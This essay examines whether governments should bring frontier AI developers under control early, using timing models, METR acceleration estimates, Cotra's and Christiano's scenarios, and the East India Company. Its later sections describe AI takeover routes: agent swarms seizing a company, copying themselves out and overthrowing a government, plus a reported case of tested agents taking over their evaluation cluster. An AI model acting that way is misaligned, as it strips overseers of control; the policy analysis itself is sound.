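# Whether States Must Take Control of Frontier AI Firms Before the Firms Grow Too Strong to Control

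## What it means to control an AI firm, and when acting early pays

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The leading American ones in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. No state owns any of them, and governments treat them roughly like other large companies. They pay tax, sign contracts and obey court orders, but otherwise decide for themselves what to build and when to sell it. Some writers on AI policy argue that governments must bring the leading developers under control soon, because a developer with a large enough technical lead could one day refuse an order and get away with it. Their critics reply that early control would give a government power that nobody could check, or would start a race between states.

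For years, the question of whether states should take control of AI firms came up mostly in AI safety circles, classified policy discussions and scenario exercises. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it became public in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over military use of the company's models.

### Control and ownership

State control of AI firms is usually discussed as nationalization, the transfer of a firm's ownership and control to the state, but ownership and control are often separate. The argument about timing concerns subordination, which means that the state can make a firm obey on development, release and use, whoever owns it. A practical test is whether the firm would stop a training run, hold back a model or permit a use it dislikes if an official ordered it to.

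A government can own shares and command very little. Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and a minority shareholder cannot give a company orders. A government can also command a great deal and own nothing. The Cairo Review describes how Beijing steers private AI companies through model registration, data rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels, and so has little need to seize them. (Obedience of this kind has its price: a lab that answers mainly to officials may lose its best researchers and fall behind.)

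For the United States the same article expects a staged escalation, and its stages make a usable ladder.

The lowest level of control is visibility, where the state learns what a firm is building. A 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Voluntary testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also belongs at this level. A June 2026 order mostly does too, since it rejected licensing and opened a voluntary 30-day channel for officials to examine models before release.

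The next level of control is conditional permission, under which the firm may release or deploy a model only on terms the state sets. The temporary restriction the government placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest American case so far.

The next rung is operational integration, in which the firm and the state combine their work through classified development, priority access to chips and power, and government direction of capacity. Anthropic's Claude models already run in classified settings, and the company has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. Unlike the other rungs, this one also gives the firm a hold over the state, because an agency that depends on a company's model cannot easily cut the company off.

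Ownership is the strongest form of control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes it for both firms.

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted "soft nationalization", in which the state gains increasing control over AI firms through reporting duties, contracts, permits and orders, without taking ownership. They stressed that they were not recommending it. They thought a full takeover would be slow, expensive and open to legal challenge. Unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, the frontier industry had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and several labs were deeply integrated into some of the world's largest corporations. The researchers identified thirteen families of lighter measures, including resident inspectors, approval of large training runs and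 seats on company boards. They expected the government to adopt these one after another as its national security concerns grew, and to nationalize firms fully only as a last resort.

An early critic objected that such obstacles weigh heavily only while officials regard AI as a normal technology, and that a government frightened of superhuman AI would find a way to resolve the legal and financial problems. The researchers replied that ownership would add little to the kinds of control the government wanted. They also expected officials to take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers were, and to try the lighter instruments in the meantime. Events since then fit the forecast fairly well. The Cairo Review judges soft nationalization to be "already underway" and says the main dispute is over authority over release, rather than ownership. The forecast does not cover whether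 the lighter instruments would still work on a developer that had pulled far ahead.

### The timing argument

That worry depends on decisive capability and enforcement power. Decisive capability is AI strong enough that its developer could defeat or ignore its home state's attempts to compel it. Enforcement power is the chance that a firm carries out the state's order.

1. A frontier developer may gain decisive capability.
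2. As it comes closer to decisive capability, the state's enforcement power over it falls.
3. Officials will not see the moment coming at which compulsion stops working.
4. So the state must subordinate the developer before that moment, without waiting for proof that it needs to.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research. Officials would have many chances to notice a developer growing stronger if takeoff lasted many years. If it lasted only months, a developer could go from valuable contractor to something much stronger between two budget cycles, perhaps with an internal model it has shown to nobody else.

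The conclusion also does not follow from the three premises alone. It requires the further assumption, which advocates often leave unstated, that a state that controls the developer is less dangerous, or at least less harmful, than a developer the state cannot control.

Opponents reject different parts of the argument. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the view of AI behind premise 1. He says that his chips are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that comparing them with atomic bombs is unproductive. If AI is a general-purpose industry of that kind, no single supplier will become able to defy a state. But Huang was criticizing the nuclear analogy, not this argument, and a technology with many harmless uses can still give its leading developer an alarming advantage in one area.

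The technology analyst Ben Thompson agrees with the advocates about how high the stakes are but draws nearly the opposite lesson about power. As Sergey summarizes him in *Questioning Power*, Thompson argues that no government would tolerate a private veto over something comparable to nuclear weapons, and that a company asserting its independence has forgotten that the government still holds the actual power. That amounts to denying premise 2, at least for the present. The soft-nationalization forecast conflicts chiefly with premise 3, because in it officials respond step by step to developments they can see.

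Others agree with much of this account of the problem but reject the proposed remedy. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, agree that a government will probably be too late if it starts preparing only once the risks are unmistakable. But they want it to build capacity early, through reporting rules, whistleblower protection, testing, secure storage of models, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. They would delay restrictions until the need was clear. So they treat the blindness in premise 3 as something a government can spend money to reduce, and they reject step 4. The philosopher Bostrom rejects it too. In his open global investment model, private ventures open to foreign investors build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work) under rules that a government defines. Anyone who favours that model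 has reason to resist nationalization.

Ajeya, in *Could a company overpower nations*, takes premise 1 seriously and proposes two remedies that don't require a state takeover. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and a third party would check both. The first rule would make it harder for a company to build up a hidden lead. Together, the two rules come close to mutual restraint, in which firms and public bodies limit each other and neither has full control.

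The unspoken assumption has drawn two criticisms. The first is that subordination could lead to state domination, meaning rule by a government, or a few people in it, that no court, legislature, electorate or rival can check. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes two kinds of AI dictatorship: a company too powerful to regulate, and a government that uses an all-powerful model to watch and manage its own population. Subordination guards against the first but may supply the means for the second. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains why the danger would be new. Even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, and AI systems loyal to one person would remove that need. The second criticism is that state control could encourage racing, which is faster and less careful development by one state or firm because it fears that another will get there first. The Cairo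 Review warns that Washington and Beijing each read the other's controls as preparation for military use. A government project, in which a state builds the most advanced AI itself or merges private developers into one effort, would look even more like such preparation.

### Knowing too little, then controlling too little

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but its harms are not yet known. By the time they are known, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

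Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the harm from leaded petrol or urban smog. Seventy years later those harms were well known, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too, a problem he called entrenchment.

Because early choices are made in ignorance, Collingridge thought decision-makers should prefer choices that are easy to correct, keep several options open and avoid large fixed costs. He did not conclude that governments should clamp down early. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A reporting duty does well by these standards, but nationalizing a frontier developer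 does badly, since a mistaken takeover would be large, expensive and hard to undo. Collingridge's dilemma supports the first half of the timing argument, but his remedy favors the lower rungs of the ladder.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with that remedy. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and someone who knows nothing about the future cannot judge how much is worth spending. Croy answered that foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. Frontier AI in 2026 surely also falls somewhere between total ignorance and full foresight, since governments have seen enough to name the dangers but not to estimate their likelihood reliably.

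In the car example, the late regulator faces roads, refineries and habits, but nobody is trying to escape control. A developer with decisive capability would be an opponent with its own aims, so theory from the study of war is useful here. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states fight when war harms both and some peaceful bargain would leave both better off. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise restraint now, because it will gain by breaking the promise once nobody can stop it. The other party then has a motive to strike first.

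In a simple example, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state would win a war with a chance of 0.3 today and 0.8 from next year on, and war costs the declining state 1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state need leave it only 0.1 a year, which is what it could expect from war at the worse odds. That stream is worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth at most 1.9, compared with 6 for attacking. In Fearon's general condition, attack is rational for the declining state when d·w2 − w1 > c(1 − d)², where w1 and w2 are the rising state's chances of victory now and later, d is the weight on the next period, and c is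 the declining state's cost of war.

Neither side in this model is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Germany's leaders had this fear about Russia's growing army in 1914, and they could not have relied on a Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this motive caused the war by itself, but it made Germany's leaders more willing to risk one.

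*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states that compete over AI. The timing argument applies it to a state and a company on its own soil, with the company as the rising party, but it fits less well there. The commitment problem arises only where no third party can enforce a bargain. Courts can ordinarily enforce a company's bargains, so a government can rely on a developer's signed promise today. The problem appears only once the developer can ignore the courts. It is therefore a consequence of premise 2, that enforcement power falls, and cannot count as evidence for it.

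A state and an AI developer can also avoid a fight by agreeing to limit the developer's power. Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, and Chadefaux (2011) formalized the idea in *Bargaining over power*. In his basic model, war never happens if the two sides can bargain over the sources of power as well as whatever they are disputing, however large or sudden the shift in power. States have struck such bargains through demilitarized zones and missile treaties. A developer might do so by letting outsiders hold some of its computing capacity, or by giving inspectors the means to halt a training run. Chadefaux shows that these bargains can fail when third parties or domestic politics make them too damaging. Third parties look like the main obstacle for AI, because a developer that holds itself back to reassure Washington loses ground to competitors that have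 made no such commitment.

### An illustration in numbers

The following figures are an illustration. Nobody has measured any of them.

Let p be the chance that the firm turns out to need control, and L the loss if it does and escapes control. Any attempt to subordinate the firm does harm C, through slower research, departing talent, worse products and the risk of abuse. An attempt succeeds with chance s0 if made now and s1 if made later. Assume for now that by waiting, the state learns whether the firm needs control.

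A state that acts now pays C for certain and still suffers the loss if control was needed and failed, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − s0)L. A state that waits pays C only if the need appears, and its expected cost is pC + p(1 − s1)L. Acting now is better when the first sum is smaller, which reduces to

C(1 − p) < p(s0 − s1)L.

The left side is the expected loss from controlling a firm that never needed to be controlled, and the right side is the expected loss from trying to take control late.

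Suppose p = 0.1, L = 100 and s0 = 0.95. If enforcement power drops by about half, to s1 = 0.5, the right side is 4.5 and acting now is worthwhile as long as C is below 5. If it drops only to 0.9, the right side is 0.5 and C must be below about 0.56. The limit on C is nine times higher in the first case, so two people who agree on the danger, its probability and the cost of control can still disagree about when to act, only because they disagree about how well a government could compel the firm later.

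If a state that takes control has a 10% chance of misusing it, at a loss of 100, the risk of abuse alone makes C at least 10. With C at 10, acting now has an expected loss of 10.5. Waiting has an expected loss of 6 if s1 is 0.5, and 2 if it is 0.9. With s1 at 0.5, the chance that the firm needs control would have to exceed about 18% for acting now to have the lower expected loss. This result depends on assuming that the state and the firm are equally likely to go wrong, with equal losses. Someone who trusts the state more than the firm will get a different answer, and algebra can't determine which assumption is right.

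Premise 3 contradicts the assumption that waiting reveals the need. Suppose officials had only a 50% chance of recognising a real need in time. With s1 at 0.9, the limit on C would then rise from 0.56 to about 5.3, so officials' failure to see the need can strengthen the case for early action as much as the state's weakness does. If officials would never recognise the need, the limit would reach 9.5, still below the 10 assigned to the risk of abuse.

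The formula also treats subordination as all or nothing, while the ladder includes cheaper steps. A programme like the one Winter and Bullock recommend would aim to raise s1. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 would be worth up to 4 on these figures, which would justify reporting rules and trained inspectors if they cost less than that. C may also differ between the two dates. Late control might come through improvised orders in a crisis and would put a stronger technology into official hands. Early control allows more years for abuse and may be impossible to reverse.

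Collingridge would have objected to using the formula at all, because he thought people making decisions about a young technology know too little to assign the probabilities it multiplies. Croy takes a middle position, in which the formula is useful for finding out what people disagree about but hardly for computing a date.

The inequality also uses fixed numbers, but the real ones would change as firms and governments react. A developer that expects a takeover at some level of capability has reason to hide its progress, hurry past that level or move work abroad, any of which lowers s1. Rival governments may see subordination as the start of a weapons programme and begin racing, which adds a loss that the inequality omits.

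## Could a government still compel a developer that had pulled far ahead?

In the illustration above, the verdict depended heavily on the government's chance of compelling the firm later. That chance depends on how big a lead one firm could build and how much it would still rely on people and machines outside its control.

In her June 2026 essay on whether a company could overpower nations, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR described one way a government's enforcement power could collapse. The essay is short, and some steps in its argument have much better support than others.

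### From a small lead to a dependent army

Cotra starts by noting that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them fast enough. She thinks people may also come to need AI to counter market fraud, propaganda and drones that can hunt a person down. Eventually every army would rely on AI to protect it from other armies' AI.

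There is good evidence for this in software but little elsewhere. A defender can also respond without a better AI, by unplugging a network, requiring paper records or arresting whoever gave the order. These measures are slow and expensive, so a state could sustain them more easily for weeks than for years.

When she wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, and she called ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. But she argues that if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will represent far more progress than it used to. The leading firm could soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's, and everyone else might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

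Cotra sees two ways the leading firm could then gain power over a state. The police and the army might come to rely on the firm's AI. If the firm had trained that AI to obey the company or its chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. The firm might instead keep its best model to itself and use it as a vast private workforce, which could develop weapons that threaten the American military.

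The two routes need different takeoff speeds. Armies take years to buy and adopt new systems, so a takeoff of a few months would leave them little time to become dependent on the firm, unless they already ran on its earlier models and simply accepted the upgrade. That is realistic now that Claude is used in classified settings. The private workforce route needs a fast takeoff, because the firm has to finish before its rivals catch up or anyone notices. Unless it attacks only with software, the firm also has to produce physical weapons. An AI can design a missile inside a data centre, but somebody has to buy the materials, build the missile and test it.

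### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every four months and the second firm is three months behind the first. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. Now suppose AI makes research run ten times faster at both firms, and the second still reaches each stage three months after the first. Those three months now contain thirty months of progress at the earlier rate, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(30/4), or about 180.

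Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed tenfold speed. If research runs only twice as fast, the lead is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The calculation also assumes that nothing leaks, but stolen models, published ideas and researchers who change employers would all shorten the three months.

It is also unclear what the leader would have 180 times as much of. Doubling times like this one usually describe task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the longest task that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the second firm's model manages eight-hour tasks, the leader's would manage tasks of about 1,440 hours, or 36 working weeks. Any company can already get that much work from one employee. The danger would depend on things task length doesn't measure: how many copies of the model the leader could run, how fast and cheaply they worked, and whether they could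 do things that no person can.

A success rate of one half is also poor when a plan has many steps. Ten such steps in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand tries, unless the AI could retry unnoticed. But a lead of only 1.7 could matter a great deal if it meant that one AI could find a certain kind of software flaw and the other could not repair it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company did not find a sustained doubling of its pace.

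Two months later, the outside evaluator METR reported a stronger finding in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

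The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the anonymous news site Bot Mutiny, relays METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other firms' are. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

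METR's estimate remains the best outside evidence. METR could also count models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, people still run the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

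Cotra's scenario needs more than a doubled pace. It needs each improvement to make the next one come faster, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that growing use of AI in research does not by itself demonstrate such a process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what would. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their model this happens when

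(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

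Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using Claude over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

Newer numbers could change that conclusion, though they come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. In October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those answers were accurate, the latest step would pass the 15% threshold as long as the new model scored less than about four and a half points above Mythos 5. But staff put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees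 do.

The other half of Cotra's premise, that the top firms are close, still held for models on sale in November 2026. Zvi reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra matched Fable on the Epoch index. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, its rivals should be falling behind, but their public scores are still close. Those scores don't cover what each firm keeps internal, though, and the scenario concerns a hidden lead.

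### What the state could withhold

For now a developer depends on its home state for nearly everything. Better AI would loosen some of these holds much sooner than others.

Frontier AI runs in data centres that are easy to find and use enormous amounts of power. A government can have one disconnected in hours, however capable the firm's software is. A firm could prepare by installing its own generators or moving machines abroad, but this would take years and depend on builders, fuel suppliers and, for a move abroad, another government's consent. Even local resistance can stop data centres from being built. At least 20 American projects collapsed because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

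Other companies also own much of the hardware that a developer relies on. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi's commentary on the interview, describes a commercial model as running on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, across a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips. A developer that defied the government would need those companies to defy the government too. But a shutdown would also hit every hospital, bank and agency that uses the model, so the government would hesitate, and in a fast takeoff that delay could be enough for the developer to escape its control.

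An order would also have to cover the computing used for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so a ban on big final runs would let most research continue.

No AI developer can replace the whole supply chain behind its chips, so a chip embargo would hurt, but slowly. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if a firm got no new chips, its share of the stock would fall to about 74% of its original level after three months and about 30% after a year. An embargo would therefore cripple a firm during a takeoff lasting several years but have little effect during one lasting a few months.

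How much a chip embargo would hurt a firm also depends on whether better algorithms can substitute for chips. Let A be the efficiency of the firm's algorithms and T its training compute. The usual model makes capability equal to A × T, so a firm with a fixed T can keep improving for as long as its researchers, or its AI, find better algorithms. The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues also considers an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Once A passes T, better algorithms no longer help and capability stops at T². Past algorithmic progress has helped large systems far more than small ones, which favours something like the alternative. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger systems because the systems were growing anyway. A firm under embargo would have every reason to look for algorithms that improve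 systems of a fixed size.

**Banks and courts.** A judge can freeze accounts, void contracts and jail executives for contempt without using any AI. Better AI might help a firm hide money or drag out a lawsuit, perhaps fairly soon, since current systems are good at drafting and software. But the firm would still have to pay for wages, power and rented machines, and the people it pays must also obey the courts. The courts' main weakness is that they are slow, and a contested case can easily take longer than a fast takeoff.

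A government has a hold on a firm through its researchers, who can resign, leak or refuse orders, and who live where the police can find them. Automating research weakens this hold more directly than any other. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, so a firm that defied a court today would need hundreds of skilled people to go along with it. If AI could do the research alone, a few executives and technicians might be enough. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI would soon play a larger role.

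**Armed force.** A software company cannot resist soldiers sent to take control of it. It might be able to if the army's communications, drones and targeting ran on its models, or if it had weapons of its own. Making weapons would require factories, suppliers and time, whereas the army could become dependent on the company simply through a series of purchases, which it can also decline to make.

Together, these holds seem to make an open, lasting break with the state nearly impossible for a firm like today's developers. But a firm that expected to become much stronger within three months would only have to delay the state by keeping officials uncertain for that long, and several of the holds work too slowly to stop it.

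### What the firm could use against the state

The most worrying asset is skill at hacking. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be narrow and to favour tasks with results that are easy to verify, such as coding and mathematics. Hacking is probably one of these tasks, because a break-in either works or fails. It threatens every means of government control that runs on software, including account freezes, surveillance and military networks, and a firm could use it without outside help. It is much less useful against a circuit breaker that an engineer operates by hand.

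AI persuasion looks less urgent. Zvi judges that AI barely improved at persuasion in 2026, partly because the companies were trying to avoid improving it. A campaign to win over voters or officials also takes time and needs channels that other companies own, such as social networks and television stations. A more ordinary danger is that a firm with important customers and a good argument may talk officials out of acting without any superhuman skill.

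In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue pays for computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. It also pays for lawyers and lobbyists. But a court can freeze a company's bank accounts, and the labs still finance much of their spending with outside investment, so frightened investors could add to the state's pressure by withholding money.

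A developer becomes harder to do without as agencies and businesses build their work around its model, but this gives it leverage only while no rival's model can do the same work. With a gap of a few points on a public index, switching would be little more than a nuisance. If the leader were the only firm able to defend the country's software, the government would lose that defense by cutting it off.

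A developer can already keep some of its progress secret. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a figure above twofold plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which read both versions, said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

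METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR made this judgment in November, four months after July. In the fast version of Cotra's scenario, the developer's entire lead lasts about that long.

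Anthropic invited METR in, which a company bent on defiance would not have done. But it also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a road map. That is a fair reason to keep them from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep them from a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality. Such inspectors would cost little compared with a takeover.

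### A company that could not obey

A government that gives orders to a firm is assuming that the firm controls its own AI. Paul Christiano fears that firms may soon lose that control. He heads the Alignment Research Center, once led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He defined superintelligence as AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

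*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a developer gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano points to a precedent from 2026, when a group of agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. In his Hinton Lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to complete one.

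Executives refuse a state order in Cotra's scenario, whereas in Christiano's they might be willing to obey but would no longer control anything, so arresting them would not help. State control over the firm would help only if the state had used it before that point to slow development or tighten security.

Christiano thinks the labs could not keep a dangerous model from thieves. If a government ordered a halt and a foreign state then stole the model, the halt would stop only the more careful party. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If he is right, a late order might do harm even if the firm obeys it, a risk the timing argument usually leaves out.

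He also supports premise 3, that officials will not see the moment coming, because he thinks risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. His dates deserve more caution. He said METR's finding about Anthropic was one of the main things that had recently changed his mind, so his forecast and METR's estimate should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

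### The case that enforcement power stays high

Sceptics doubt that AI will advance so quickly, that one developer will pull far ahead, or both. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that date is right, officials would have more than a decade to watch the firms, train inspectors and write laws, and premise 3 would look weak. But Erdil's 20% is twice the chance of needing control used in the earlier illustration, so his view is a poor argument for doing nothing.

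Several constraints may delay AI progress. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, so limited computing power would hold back even a very clever automated researcher. Investors and power companies may be unable to pay for ever larger systems, and today's models lack some basic ability to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host says he has long argued that this gap makes the models less productive, although he expects superintelligence by 2030. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion.

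Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, expects recursive self-improvement within a year but rejects the idea that one developer would pull far ahead. In Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he calls AI a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and the market keeps any one system from dominating. He is arguing against human extinction, a more extreme outcome than a company defying its government, but his point about payment still applies because a developer with paying customers has to keep them. It applies poorly to Cotra's second route, in which a firm stops selling its best model and lives on the money it has already raised.

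The better argument that a government could still compel the leader is that other firms are close behind. If the second firm is three months behind and research runs at twice its old speed, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.8 on the earlier assumptions. A government could hire the second and third firms to search government networks for intrusions by the leader, take over its contracts and explain to officials what its models can do. Those firms would be glad of the work, and their help would make up for much of the skill the state lacks, while the physical holds would supply the force. If research ran at ten times its old speed, the same three months would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 180, and the rivals' help might be worth very little. The argument therefore depends on evidence that research has not sped up anything like that much. At present that evidence is fairly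 strong, at least for the one firm that has let outsiders look.

A government's power to compel the leading developer also depends on what the government does before any dispute starts. A rival can replace the leader quickly only if it already has security clearances, working contracts and access to the same classified systems. An army that has spent five years building its systems around one developer's model will find the second-best model hard to use, even if the technical gap is small.

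## The East India Company: a firm with an army, brought under the state late

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company, a private English trading company, in 1600. From 1757 it conquered much of India, and by 1803 its army was about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament left it largely alone until 1773 and then took 85 years to absorb it. Parliament's success is some evidence against the claim that late control of a strong firm usually fails.

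### What the Company had, and what it needed from London

Royal charters gave the Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia and let it make laws in its settlements. Charles II added the right to raise troops, make peace with non-Christian rulers and mint money. Stern (2011), in *The Company-State*, challenged the old idea that these traders became rulers almost by accident. According to a summary in Reviews in History, he argued that they were thinking about sovereignty long before they held much land. In 1689, almost seventy years before the Company's conquests, the directors told their officials in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation" in India. They stated this ambition in private letters that ministers had little reason to read.

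In 1757 Robert Clive, commanding the Company's troops, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022) quotes Clive telling Parliament in 1769 that the Company had twenty million subjects, revenue of £5–6 million a year and 50,000 soldiers. Clive had made his fortune in Bengal and may have been boasting, since another estimate for those years puts the army at about 30,000. But even 30,000 soldiers would have made the Company a considerable military power, and the revenue he claimed was roughly half what the British government raised.

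The company's army kept growing. In Open's *The First Predator*, the historian William Dalrymple puts it at 260,000 men in 1803. The Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of his work, puts it at nearly 200,000, twice the size of the British army.

The Company still depended heavily on Britain. Its monopoly existed only because English law kept competitors out, and it sold most of its Asian goods in England. It relied on the Royal Navy against the French, and the Crown lent it regiments when it needed them, according to the National Army Museum. When its money ran out, only the government could lend enough to save it. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, where the courts had authority over them and their property.

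### Parliament takes control, 1773 to 1858

Parliament first looked into the conquests in 1767. Lord Chatham, the prime minister, held that Bengal belonged by right to the Crown, but the ministry accepted the Company's offer of £400,000 a year and left the question of ownership undecided.

**The Regulating Act of 1773** followed a financial crash. War in southern India, corruption, a severe famine in Bengal and the loss of American tea sales to smugglers had drained the Company's finances, but the directors kept paying dividends of 12% or more. In July 1772 they admitted that they were about £1.3 million short for the next three months' payments. Lord North's government lent them £1.4 million, capped the dividend and required accounts every half-year. Parliament declared in the Act's preamble, which Fordham University reproduces, that the Company's chartered powers had proved "not to have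 sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses".

The act put Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, whom Parliament named for the first five years. It also required the directors to pass on their Indian correspondence to ministers, and it let the Crown set up a court in Calcutta with its own judges. The directors said they would rather refuse the loan than accept these terms. They fought hardest over appointments, because a letter to India and its reply took ten months, so whoever chose the governor-general in effect chose the policy. North compromised, and the right to appoint returned to the Company after five years.

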